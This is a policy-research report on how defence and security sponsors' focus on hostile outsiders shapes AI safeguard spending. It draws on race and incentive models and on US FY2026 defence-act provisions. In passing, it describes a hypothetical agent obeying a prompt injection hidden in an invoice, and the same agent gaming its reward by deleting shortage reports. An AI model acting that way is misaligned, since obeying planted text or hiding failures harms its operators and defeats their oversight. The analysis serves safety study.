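# How a sponsor's dominant threat model shapes which AI safeguards get built

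## What a threat model is and why the sponsor's choice could matter

Nobody can guard an artificial intelligence (AI) system against every danger, so someone has to decide which dangers come first. That decision often falls to the sponsor, the body that pays for or buys the system and sets its requirements. The sponsor works from a threat model, an account of what could go wrong, who or what would cause it, and what needs protection. Defence ministries, intelligence agencies and cybersecurity companies exist largely to deal with hostile outsiders, so their threat models probably start there. It is an open question whether they then spend too little on preventing failures in their own systems that involve no enemy.

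The answer also matters outside these organisations. The US Defense Department buys more technology than any other part of the federal government, and according to Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026), its demands on contractors can become de facto rules well beyond the military.

The term tends to imply an adversary. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, describes *threat modeling* as a form of risk assessment that models the attack and defence sides of a system. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, objects that such a method protects a system from its surroundings and is poorly suited to finding the harm the system does to them. Khlaaf prefers to start from hazards, meaning conditions that can lead to harm, and counts a threat as one type of hazard. A broad sense of "threat model" that includes accidents is more useful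 for comparing sponsors, because it makes it possible to ask whether a sponsor left accidents out. A sponsor's dominant threat model is the threat it puts first in its strategy, budget and requirements.

### One agent, eight safeguards

Suppose a defence ministry buys a language-model agent, a program that uses a model like those behind chatbots to plan tasks and carry them out through other software. The agent reads stock records at military depots, works out which spare parts are running low and orders more. A foreign intelligence service might steal the model, plant false records in its training data, or hide an instruction in a supplier's invoice so that the agent obeys it. Security researchers call the last of these prompt injection. Measures against such hostile outsiders are external safeguards.

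The agent can also do damage when nobody is attacking it. It may read a blank stock field as zero and order ten thousand fuel pumps. Or, if its developers rewarded it for keeping the number of shortage reports low, it may learn to delete the reports. Deleting them would be misalignment, the pursuit of objectives other than those the developers or operators intended. Internal safeguards are meant to prevent harm that the sponsor's own system causes without enemy action, whether through misalignment or a mistake. They are needed even when the underlying model is well aligned. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that unsafe behaviour can still emerge from an agent's tools, memory and multi-step control loops.

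Use restrictions, by contrast, limit the customer. A contract that forbids the ministry to use the agent for choosing bombing targets does nothing about the fuel pumps. Such terms are ordinary, and Chatham House's *Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) gives limits on certain countries, certain industries and use by children as examples. But a filter that the supplier runs to block forbidden uses may also catch malfunctions, so a sponsor that has it removed to gain freedom of action could lose an internal safeguard too.

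The table takes eight common safeguards for the depot agent and asks of each what it would do against an enemy and what it would do if there were none. (A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training; whoever holds them can run the model.)

| Safeguard | Against an enemy | With no enemy | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight encryption | Makes a stolen copy useless | Nothing | External |
| Data-provenance checks | Expose records from an unknown or hostile source | Little: an honest source can still be wrong | External |
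| Input filters | Block instructions hidden in an invoice | Block stray text that the agent could mistake for an order | Both |
| Access limits | Confine an intruder who takes over the agent's account | Confine an agent that picks a wrong action | Both |
| Failure testing | Little, unless the testers also play attackers | Finds ordinary tasks on which the agent goes wrong | Internal |
| Behaviour monitoring | Flags signs of a takeover | Flags orders that do not fit the task | Both |
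| Stop function | Cuts off a hijacked agent | Halts a malfunctioning one | Both |
| Staged release | Little | Shows a new version's defects at one depot before it reaches the rest | Internal |

Half the rows are marked "both". Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) sort safeguards more strictly in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, putting encryption, data validation, input sanitising and access control under security and emergency shutdown under safety. But they also want live monitoring to look for both dangerous anomalies and signs of intrusion, and they note that a shutdown mechanism needs protection from tampering. Input filters are marked "both" because Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* that filters a determined attacker can get round still reduce accidental harm.

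The shared rows count against the suspicion that sponsors focused on enemies neglect other risks. If much of what a ministry buys against spies also restrains its own agent, a lopsided threat model does less damage than it seems to. This effect is called carry-over. It is limited because someone still has to set up a shared safeguard with a particular failure in mind. Menon and Vidalis's *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts* discusses shutdown as one case. An organisation under cyber attack may switch a system off and restore a backup, while safety engineers want the system to degrade gracefully, since an abrupt stop can itself cause a failure. A depot agent that stops abruptly halfway through an order would shut out the intruder but leave the stock records wrong. Monitoring is limited in the same way, because a watch list of stolen passwords and odd log-ins will never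 flag a fully authorised agent that is ordering fuel pumps.

### Safety and security

Lin and colleagues illustrate the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender adds a checksum, a short number computed from the text, and the receiver computes it again to see whether noise has changed anything. This doesn't protect against a person who alters the message, because that person can compute a new checksum to match. To detect deliberate changes, the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key.

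So security assumes an opponent who adapts, and that changes the arithmetic. Qi and colleagues observe that a failure which accident would trigger once in a million tries is one that an attacker in control of the route may trigger every time. Safety engineers can therefore estimate frequencies from past failures, at least for the common ones, while security engineers tend to plan for the worst case. Engineers often write risk as

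risk = likelihood × consequence

and in safety work they treat the two factors as independent. Menon and Vidalis point out that in security they are not: a bigger prize gives the attacker a stronger motive, so likelihood rises with consequence.

Safety and security also differ in when protection counts as sufficient. In safety, it is sufficient when the remaining harm is tolerable. British law, for instance, requires those responsible for a system to reduce its safety risk "as low as reasonably practicable", so they may leave out a measure if they can show that it is out of proportion to the benefit. Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, finds no such stopping point for security against an adaptive opponent, only whatever standard the system's owner chooses.

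Researchers disagree about where safety ends and security begins. Lin and colleagues go by intent, treating accidents as safety problems and attacks as security problems. Khlaaf goes by the direction of harm, using "safety" for preventing harm the system does to its surroundings and "security" for preventing harm they do to it. The two tests often agree, but they would differ if the agent obeyed the instruction hidden in the invoice and wiped a depot's records. The whole incident would be a security matter if judged by intent, but under Khlaaf's test it would start as a security failure and end as a safety failure.

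They also disagree about misalignment. Lin and colleagues count it as a safety problem. Khlaaf excludes alignment from safety because a system that does exactly what its owner wants can still injure other people. Singhal argues that a developer checking whether its model evades control is enforcing a boundary the developer set itself, and that this is security work. Singhal notes that Britain made the shift from safety to security explicit in 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The argument has some merit, but the institute's name is weak evidence of what its work prevents, and Singhal grants that security measures can lower real risks.

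The labels "safety" and "security" are unreliable in older industries as well. *The SEMA referential framework* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet, 2010) compared their use across power grids, nuclear plants and telecommunications and found inconsistencies and overlaps. Anyone comparing sponsors therefore has to look at which failure a measure would stop. A ministry might well use its security budget to fund an internal safeguard against misaligned agents, under the heading of "insider threat". That term means harm from someone, or by extension an AI system, that already has authorised access.

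### From strategy to acceptance

A sponsor's view of danger reaches the finished product in stages, from a strategy to a requirement, a contract clause, a test and a formal acceptance. American rules describe these stages in the most detail. Suppose the ministry follows them, and its strategy covers theft, tampering and speed. The danger of blank stock fields is missing from the start because nobody has thought about it.

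The sponsor's threat model could still shape an AI system the government buys if officials know enough to write it into the requirements. They often lack the expert help to do so. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that officials at all five agencies it examined complained of too little access to technical experts. Some purchases have no AI requirements at all. The General Services Administration, the government's central buying agency, bought software for tracking building maintenance and received a chatbot that the vendor had added without being asked.

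The next stage is the contract, where the terms an agency can demand depend largely on how it buys the AI. The procurement lawyer Jessica Tillipman describes the main routes in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026). When an agency buys AI as ordinary commercial software, the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main US rulebook for such purchases, limits its power to demand more than the market customarily offers. An AI feature added to an existing licence inherits that licence's terms. A fully negotiated contract gives the agency the most freedom to set terms, but it is slow, and agencies in a hurry avoid it. "Other transaction" agreements, which the Defense Department uses for prototypes, fall outside the regulation and contain whatever the two sides agree. Leaders can get a term into contracts quickly if they care about it, but a test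 for blank fields has no such backing. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) describes a January 2026 Pentagon strategy memo that gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts.

Even when officials recognise a danger, the contract may not require a safeguard against it. The US disaster agency, FEMA, wanted a vendor to keep testing an AI planning tool after the award, but it had used an existing contract to meet its deadlines. GAO found that the contract's terms did not let FEMA require this testing.

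According to GAO's summary of the White House budget office's April 2025 guidance, agencies "should" write terms on data, privacy and dependence on a single vendor into their contracts, but are only "encouraged" to test a product before they buy it. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 46.5*, an agency that accepts goods or services acknowledges that they conform to the contract's requirements on quality and quantity. If the contract never mentions blank fields, an agent can conform to it and still order the pumps. The agent also changes after acceptance, since suppliers keep replacing the model inside. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) notes that public guidance on buying AI now stresses version control, the right to roll back, and evaluation before a new version goes into service.

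Haste, scarce expertise and commercial terms would be enough to explain these gaps, even if the sponsor were not focused on enemies. Tillipman argues in Washington Technology that the same procurement routes also make it hard for the government to obtain audit rights and protection for its data, both of which a sponsor worried about spies would want. A missing internal safeguard is therefore weak evidence, on its own, of the sponsor's threat model. A better test is whether procurement preserves clauses against theft and tampering while dropping internal safeguards.

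### Four kinds of sponsor, three predictions

Four kinds of organisation allow that comparison. Defence ministries buy systems for use against other armed forces. Intelligence agencies need to protect their secrets from foreign intelligence services. Cybersecurity companies fund their own products, which customers buy for protection against attackers. National AI institutes mostly pay for tests and research rather than systems to use, and their governments decide whether that work focuses on hostile actors or on the models' own failures.

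The hypothesis is that internal safeguards get lower priority when an outside enemy dominates the sponsor's threat model. It leads to three predictions, but none of them would by itself show underinvestment in internal safeguards. Showing that would also require evidence that moving money from external to internal safeguards would lower total expected harm.

The prediction is that an enemy-focused sponsor's requirements name internal hazards less often than external ones. Only binding requirements with a test attached count, since a strategy can mention reliability without committing anyone to it. Requirements from such a sponsor that treat both kinds of danger with equal force would be evidence against the prediction, and the US military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, is a possible example. As quoted in *System Safety* by Fairley, Pyster and Squires, the standard aims for "acceptable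 risk" within the constraints of operational effectiveness, time and cost. A Defense Department page, also called *System Safety*, lists eight elements of the process, from documenting hazards to formally accepting the risk that remains. The military therefore does recognise that its own equipment can kill people, though the standard may not govern language-model agents in practice.

One prediction is that **internal safeguards receive less money and fewer staff**. Qi and colleagues mention two American research programmes that seem to fit. The National Science Foundation, a civilian funder, excluded work on adversaries from its programme on safe learning systems, while DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, paid for defences against deliberate deception of AI. But the two funders may simply be dividing the work sensibly. Budgets that give internal failures an equal or larger share would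 count against the prediction. So would civilian sponsors that aren't concerned with an enemy but spend just as little on internal failures, because the threat model would then not explain the low spending. Some safeguards, such as access limits, serve both purposes, and counting all spending on them as external would produce the predicted gap whether or not it exists.

If a sponsor worries mainly about enemies, internal safeguards such as tests and stop functions should arrive mostly after accidents, such as a crash, a wrongful killing or a mass outage. Internal safeguards that the sponsor paid for before anything had gone wrong would count against this prediction, particularly if they were expensive and nobody outside had demanded them. If external safeguards also appear only after a theft or a breach, the pattern shows that large organisations learn from harm of any kind, and the sponsor's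 fear of enemies doesn't explain it.

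## Theories of why one threat crowds out another

A sponsor can fear an enemy and still guard against accidents. If enemy-focused sponsors do neglect internal safeguards, some mechanism must link the fear to the neglect. Economists and organisational researchers have proposed several, most without AI in mind, and some apply equally well when there is no enemy.

### Paying for what can be counted

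Suppose a school pays its teachers by their pupils' test scores. The teachers may work harder, but they may also drop whatever the test leaves out, such as curiosity or clear speech. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, turned this worry into a model. A buyer hires a worker who has several tasks. The worker puts effort t₁ into one, t₂ into another and so on, at a personal cost C(t), and the effort brings the buyer a benefit B(t). The buyer cannot see effort, only signals of it that contain random error. For a task that nobody can measure, the error is infinitely large. The worker's pay is a fixed sum plus a bonus rate α on each signal, and a worker who dislikes risk also suffers from the noise in the bonus. The best contract maximises the two sides' combined gain,

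B(t) − C(t) − ½ r αᵀΣα

where r is the worker's dislike of risk and Σ holds the variances of the errors. The worker, for their part, chooses whatever effort pays best.

With a single task, the only lesson is that a noisier signal deserves a weaker bonus. With two tasks, of which the buyer can measure only task 1, the best bonus on that task becomes

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

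Here B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on each task, and σ₁² is the error variance for task 1. The most important term, C₁₂, is positive when effort on one task makes effort on the other more costly. In that case, the bonus should shrink. If the unmeasured task is valuable enough, the buyer should pay no bonus, even if the other task can be measured perfectly.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's example is a builder remodelling a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail, and a job with no attention to detail is worthless. For a flat fee, the builder will willingly do a certain amount of work and divide it as the owner asks. Any bonus for speed, however small, makes the builder focus only on speed. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even for a builder who doesn't mind risk. This may be why bonuses for finishing on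 time are rare in home remodelling and common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and check quality.

Suppose the ministry pays the supplier of its depot agent a bonus for every week saved and for every simulated break-in the agent withstands. A week of engineering work on blank stock fields earns neither bonus, so the firm loses money by doing it. That work can go undone even if nobody at the firm is cynical.

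The model only partly supports the idea that fear of enemies causes neglect, because the result depends on ease of measurement. A civilian agency that paid for speed and user numbers would get the same neglect. Resistance to intrusion is also only partly measurable. A test covers only the attacks the testers thought of, and an adaptive opponent will look for others, so the bonus could crowd out deeper security work too. Some internal failures are easy to count. The ministry could feed the agent a thousand records with blank fields and count the bad orders. The failures most at risk of neglect, whether internal or caused by an attacker, are those that nobody has thought to test for.

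A buyer who understood the model would also avoid this problem. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest weakening the bonus and restricting what the worker may do, and they see the rigid rules of bureaucracies as a sensible response to work that is hard to measure. They also suggest splitting the job, so that one person does the measurable tasks for a strong bonus and another does the rest for pay that depends less on results. For the ministry, that would mean a test office with its own budget and no stake in the delivery date. If sponsors with such offices neglect internal failures as much as sponsors without them, poor measurement is probably not the main cause of the neglect.

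The same distortion can occur in the AI system itself. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies the multitask result to an AI system that optimises its developers' performance measure. The depot agent that learns to delete shortage reports would be an example of this distortion.

### Racing an enemy

In some theories, speed matters because a rival might develop the technology first. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes defeat by a rival as an immediate risk and misalignment as a future one. If a state values its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, any pause for safety makes it worse off for as long as the rival keeps developing its own.

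The standard model comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), in which Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagine n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability c between 0 and some maximum μ, then chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care which team succeeds, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

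The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team gains by departing alone. Suppose the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and beating a rival rather than losing to it is worth se. But the team would have won anyway in one case out of n, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, so

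s = μ/(en)

up to a maximum of 1. Below that maximum, doubling the enmity halves the safety level.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the game for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With two teams and μ = 1.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
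| e = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| e = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

Lower enmity helps in every column. This result is the closest formal theory comes to this report's hypothesis, since s is an internal safeguard and e measures how much the sponsor fears an outsider. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, built a more general model and again found that more hostile states choose the same or lower safety, whatever they know about each other. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* adds that the state running behind cuts corners on safety mainly when it is both very hostile and fairly close to the leader.

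The result on information has held up less well. Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that knowledge of capabilities, a team's own or its rivals', could make the race more dangerous. In their model the team with the top score always wins, so a leader who sees a rival close behind has a strong reason to cut corners on safety. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, luck also affects who wins. They find that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless a small lead is nearly decisive, because two close rivals gain little by cutting corners, while a state that doesn't know its rival's capabilities may wrongly believe it is losing. They give the missile race of the 1950s as an example. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles in a hurry. By 1961, when it learned of the mistake, the United States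 had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

How quickly rivals learn what the other has done also matters. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that can stop for good at any moment. If each sees at once when the other stops, the race ends at a definite point, provided the danger eventually outweighs the profit from going further. If they find out too slowly, racing forever becomes an equilibrium and disaster is certain. Transparency doesn't always help, though, because firms that trust each other only moderately may each wait for the other to stop first. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh let firms slow down and speed up again. When firms can hide what they have built until they release it, restraint is harder to sustain, because a cheat can build up a longer lead before the rival reacts. For defence ministries and intelligence agencies,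 secrecy protects systems from theft but may also make it harder for both sides to slow down.

Theorists disagree about whether the prospect of a terrible accident would slow a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that it would not. In its analysis, the disaster hurts both sides whoever causes it, so its size does not affect their decision to race. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach the opposite conclusion about states racing towards superintelligence. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and that the harm from losing control exceeds the value of winning. The papers seem to disagree because they make different assumptions about whether a state's own restraint changes the risk it faces.

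In Roussel and colleagues' formulas, when two evenly matched states compete for a winner-takes-all prize with little technical uncertainty (σ = 0.1), a state will pause alongside a paused rival if it puts the harm from losing control above about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. To pause while the rival races, it would have to put the harm at about 8.9 times that value. Roussel and colleagues stress that states act on the harm they perceive, so a sponsor's threat model could do real damage by making that harm look smaller. If the harm were really 10 times the value of a safe win but a government counted internal harm at a tenth of its size, it would act on a ratio of 1 and race even against a paused rival.

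*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides a little behavioural evidence. Participants responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. But the experiment was a simplified game, and procurement officials have to satisfy lawyers and auditors and stay within budgets, which the players did not.

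A larger gap in the race models is that they don't explain why a sponsor would keep one kind of safeguard and cut the other. They trade safety against speed, but security also slows development, because it takes time to vet training data and lock down the computers that hold a model's weights. A sponsor in a pure race should therefore cut both. It might do so even without a rival. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the pressure to race into impatience, harm that falls on others and the contest itself, and impatience affects even a sponsor with no competitor.

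### Attention and competing goals

People can budget only for the dangers they hear about. *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm* (Ocasio, 1997) argues that what decision-makers do depends on which issues hold their attention, which depends on the situation and on how the firm's rules, resources and relationships route issues to them. In a ministry, a report of foreign hacking might go to the minister's morning briefing while a report of a strange fuel-pump order goes to a maintenance office. The ministry would then act mostly on the hacking, even if everyone involved cared about both dangers.

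This account fits the hypothesis better than the multitask model does, because it explains why an enemy in particular would crowd out other dangers. But it can easily become circular. According to *Research frontiers on the attention-based view of the firm* (2024), the theory defines strategy as the pattern of an organisation's attention. If so, a researcher cannot infer a ministry's attention from its strategy and then claim that the attention caused the strategy. The researcher would have to measure attention separately, for instance by checking which incidents officials must report to their superiors and how quickly.

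Attention might not be enough to prevent accidents. Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however hard their operators try. These systems are complex, so small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw. They are also tightly coupled, so one fault sets off the next before anyone can step in. The depot agent could become such a system if its orders went straight to suppliers whose own software reacted at once. Safeguards also add parts to a system, which gives faults more ways to combine.

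The high-reliability school is more hopeful. Its members studied organisations that seemed to run dangerous operations with few accidents, and they credited leaders who put safety first, backup systems, constant training and a habit of learning from mistakes. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes Scott Sagan's concession that the school does not assume people are perfectly rational. Its members believe a well-designed organisation can make up for individual weaknesses. One of their standard cases, the flight deck of a US Navy aircraft carrier, is awkward for the idea that one threat crowds out another. The Navy exists to fight enemies, yet it puts great effort into keeping its aircraft from killing its own crew. However, a crash on deck is visible, frequent enough to learn from and deadly to the people in charge, while failures of an AI agent may be none of these.

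In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan tested the two schools on the history of US nuclear weapons and ended up closer to Perrow's view. High-reliability theorists assume that leaders can put safety first, whereas Sagan treats safety as competing with other goals, including readiness for war, cost and the interests of particular units. On this view, a military sponsor might recognise and document an internal danger but still forgo a safeguard that would make a weapon slower to use.

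In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2011), Dulac, Marais and Leveson doubt that the high-reliability findings apply to complex, high-risk systems. Even if they do, reliability is a poor substitute for safety, because the depot agent could meet its specification every day and still order the fuel pumps.

### A budget of four

How much harm such a bias does depends on more than the bias. The example below is an illustration with invented numbers. A sponsor has a budget of 4 and spends x on external safeguards and y on internal ones. Expected harm is

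100e^(−x) + 100e^(−y)

In a simple model, external and internal threats each start at 100 units of harm, and the sponsor has a budget of 4. Each unit of spending on a threat removes about 63% of its remaining harm. The best split is 2 and 2, which leaves a total harm of 27.1. If the sponsor counts internal harm at a tenth of its true size, it will spend 3.15 on external safeguards and 0.85 on internal ones. It will then estimate the remaining harm at 8.6, but the true figure is 47.1, almost all of it internal.

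This calculation assumes that external safeguards do not reduce internal failures, but some do, as the depot agent's access limits showed. If half of x carries over to internal failures, the second term becomes 100e^(−(y + 0.5x)), and the results change a great deal. The table also includes results for a carry-over of a quarter.

| Share of x that carries over | Best split (x, y) | Harm | Biased sponsor's split (x, y) | Harm |
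|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00, 2.00 | 27.1 | 3.15, 0.85 | 47.1 |
| A quarter | 2.45, 1.55 | 20.1 | 3.77, 0.23 | 33.2 |
| Half | 3.13, 0.87 | 13.1 | 4.00, 0.00 | 15.4 |

The sponsor's bias is the same in every row. It adds 20 to expected harm when nothing carries over but only about 2 when half carries over, even though the sponsor then spends nothing on internal safeguards.

The biased split in the top row and the best split in the bottom row are nearly the same, with about 79% and 78% of the budget going to external threats. An auditor who saw only the spending could not tell the serious mistake from the right answer. An even split can also be worse than the biased one. When half of x carries over, spending 2 and 2 leaves a harm of 18.5, compared with 15.4 under the biased sponsor.

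A lopsided budget is therefore not enough to show underinvestment. If a share k of external spending carries over, then in this example moving a small sum from x to y lowers total harm when

(1 − k) × remaining internal harm > remaining external harm

The factor 1 − k accounts for the internal protection that money was already providing when it was spent on external safeguards. When half of that protection carries over (k = 0.5), the biased sponsor leaves 13.5 of internal harm and 1.8 of external harm. Half of 13.5 is about 6.8, which is more than 1.8, so this sponsor still underinvests in internal safeguards, but doing so does little extra harm. At k = 1 nobody could underinvest, since every external safeguard would reduce internal harm as much as an internal one.

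Real safeguards won't follow these curves, but the general test is still to compare how much harm the next unit of money would prevent on each side. That requires estimates of the remaining harm and of carry-over, neither of which appears in a budget. Carry-over can also run the other way, as with behaviour monitoring. If half of y worked against enemies and none of x worked against internal failures, the biased sponsor would be left with a harm of 24.4 when 13.1 was possible. And if Perrow is right that safeguards can themselves cause accidents, the next unit may do less good than the curves imply, or even some harm.

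### Rival explanations

When a sponsor underinvests in a safeguard, the cause may be haste, cost, politics, poor measurement or immature science rather than fear of an enemy. Researchers have to distinguish the effects of each from those of the threat model.

Haste should weaken every safeguard that delays delivery, including the external ones. But fear of an enemy also causes haste, as in the race models, so the effects of fear and haste are hard to separate. The useful comparison is with civilian buyers who have tight deadlines and no enemy.

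The cost explanation is easier to check. A supplier can often sell the same encryption to every customer, but testing an agent on the ordinary work of one ministry's depots requires tests built for that purpose. If price explains the gap, sponsors will buy cheap internal safeguards as readily as cheap external ones. If they don't, price is not the full explanation.

If politics shapes which safeguards get built, safeguards should tend to change when governments do. Roussel and colleagues point out that a four-year presidential cycle gives weight to short-term decisions that may go against a country's long-term interest. When a new government drops a requirement for internal testing while the enemy and the official assessment of it stay the same, the change of government is the more likely cause.

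Under the multitask explanation, a sponsor neglects dangers that are hard to measure. Even a sponsor preoccupied with enemies would then guard well against crashes and outages, which leave a clear record, and badly against subtle sabotage. If its threat model were the cause, the same sponsor would guard better against sabotage than against crashes and outages. The two causes can also reinforce each other, because a sponsor that worries only about attackers will pay for tests of attacks and never develop a way to measure other dangers.

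Immature science is the explanation most favourable to sponsors. Perhaps nobody yet knows how to prevent some internal failures, so money spent on them would mostly be wasted. In the worked example without carry-over, if internal spending works at only a fifth of the original rate, the best split is still almost even, at 2.01 and 1.99, because so much internal harm is left to remove. The rate has to fall to about a twentieth of the original before an unbiased sponsor would choose 3.04 and 0.96, close to the biased budget. A sponsor in that position would have good reason to buy few internal safeguards, but also good reason to fund research into better ones, so immature science is a poor excuse for funding neither.

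## What US national security rules require of AI systems

Between December 2025 and October 2026, the United States rewrote much of what it requires of AI in its armed forces and intelligence agencies. Congress passed a defence act with several sections on AI, the Pentagon adopted an AI strategy, and President Donald Trump signed a memorandum covering AI across national security. An older directive on autonomous weapons still applied. These texts are public, apart from some classified annexes, so we can use them for a first check of the prediction that a sponsor focused on enemies will name internal hazards less often than external ones and set weaker requirements for them.

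### The defence act for fiscal 2026

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) every year to set policy for the armed forces. The act for fiscal 2026 became law on 18 December 2025. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the Defense Department 180 days, or until mid-June 2026, to adopt a policy on the cybersecurity of its AI. The policy must address seven threats. Six require an attacker: tampering with a model, attacks through suppliers, prompt injection, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions), extraction (copying a model by questioning it at length) and serialization attacks (hiding malicious code in the file that stores a model). The seventh, data leakage, can also happen by accident.

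The same section requires standards for testing, auditing and monitoring, which are usually the main parts of an internal safeguard, but it ties them to resilience "against corruption and unauthorized manipulation". A tester who worked from that wording would check whether an intruder could make the depot agent order ten thousand fuel pumps, but might never check whether a blank stock field could cause the same order. The department also had to give Congress a report on its AI security by 31 August 2026, covering topics including foreign models and AI software that staff use without permission.

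*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the Secretary of Defense to draw up a security framework for AI contractors and make it binding through the department's supplement to the Federal Acquisition Regulation or similar action. The framework covers theft and accidental exposure, tampering, poisoned data, counterfeit parts and workforce risks, including insider threats. The strictness of the rules depends on how much damage would follow if someone stole a system or tampered with it, not on the damage a system might do on its own.

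Under the section's definitions, the technology that contractors must protect includes software for evaluating whether an AI system is trustworthy. Contractors must therefore guard such tests against theft, but the section does not require them to run any.

When imposing a security requirement, the secretary must weigh its benefit against the harm of slowing AI development. The section also sets no date for the contract rules, only for a progress update after 180 days. Both suggest that Congress was not guided by fear of enemies alone.

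*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) deals with a system's own performance. It requires a team under the department's chief digital and AI officer to start work by 1 June 2026 and write a standard framework for assessing AI models by 1 June 2027. The framework must include performance standards, test procedures, documentation, compliance with the department's ethical principles and security requirements. The department must then assess all its "major" AI systems by 1 January 2028. A major system has at least 500 users a year and affects an information system that is officially high-impact or that would cause serious harm "if compromised". The depot agent might qualify, though partly because of what an intruder could do through it.

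This internal safeguard includes a test, so it counts against the prediction. It is weaker than the security sections because the framework is due a year after the cybersecurity policy, and the section does not require the department to write the framework into contracts. Immature science could explain the delay. Section 1513 directs the secretary to build on existing security standards, including a long series of NIST publications, while the assessment team has to produce much of its framework from scratch.

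*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025) requires a steering committee of senior officers and officials to be set up by 1 April 2026. The committee must prepare for AI systems more advanced than any that now exist, including artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that matches people across most mental work. Much of its task is to assess whether adversaries are pursuing such systems, how they might use them, and how to defend against that use. It must also assess "the capability for humans to override artificial intelligence", which is the closest these four sections come to addressing the danger of losing control of a system. A report on the committee's work is due by 31 January 2027, with a public version, and the committee's mandate ends in December 2027.

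Counting hazards can overstate the imbalance. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists the two sections on attacks under the act's cybersecurity subtitle, which would not be expected to cover problems such as blank stock fields. It lists the assessment team and the steering committee under a separate subtitle on AI. For the intelligence agencies, the act also contains both guidance against theft and sabotage and testing standards that include safety. Lawfare, a site for national security law, describes the act as pairing its provisions on innovation with numerous safety provisions. That is a fair description of the topics, but only the security framework has a route into contractor rules.

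### "Speed wins"

On 9 January 2026, three weeks after the act became law, the Department of War (2026), as the administration calls the Defense Department, issued a new AI strategy. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a briefing for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes the strategy and two accompanying memoranda as setting a wartime-speed agenda. The strategy describes military AI as a race for the foreseeable future and directs the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect ...".

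The strategy does not define alignment. "Imperfect alignment" most naturally refers to misaligned AI systems, but it could conceivably mean offices and policies that don't yet fit together, because the document also uses the word in its everyday sense, as when the secretary orders existing guidance brought into line with the new policy. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* reports that a later strategy, which covers warships and Marine units, adopts the same trade-off, which the article interprets as being about the AI systems themselves.

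On the technical reading, the line shows that the sponsor knew of an internal danger and ranked it below an external one. It doesn't show that the ranking is wrong. Slowness might be the greater risk for a model that drafts routine memos, while imperfect alignment might be the greater risk for an agent that helps choose targets. The strategy applies one ranking to every system, without estimating either risk or specifying when the order would reverse.

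Its practical instructions are better evidence of the cause. They require officials to eliminate "blockers", including delays in test and evaluation, which matter for internal failures, and delays in authorisations to operate, the approvals that let a system run on a military network after a security review. The instructions put pressure on both kinds of safeguard, which fits the haste explanation better than the idea that one kind of threat crowds out the other.

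The two kinds of safeguard may still differ in how easily they can be waived. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute. The contractor security rules and the new assessment framework are both based on statute. Many of the older requirements for preventing accidents, such as the military's system safety standard, are departmental policy, so they look easier to waive.

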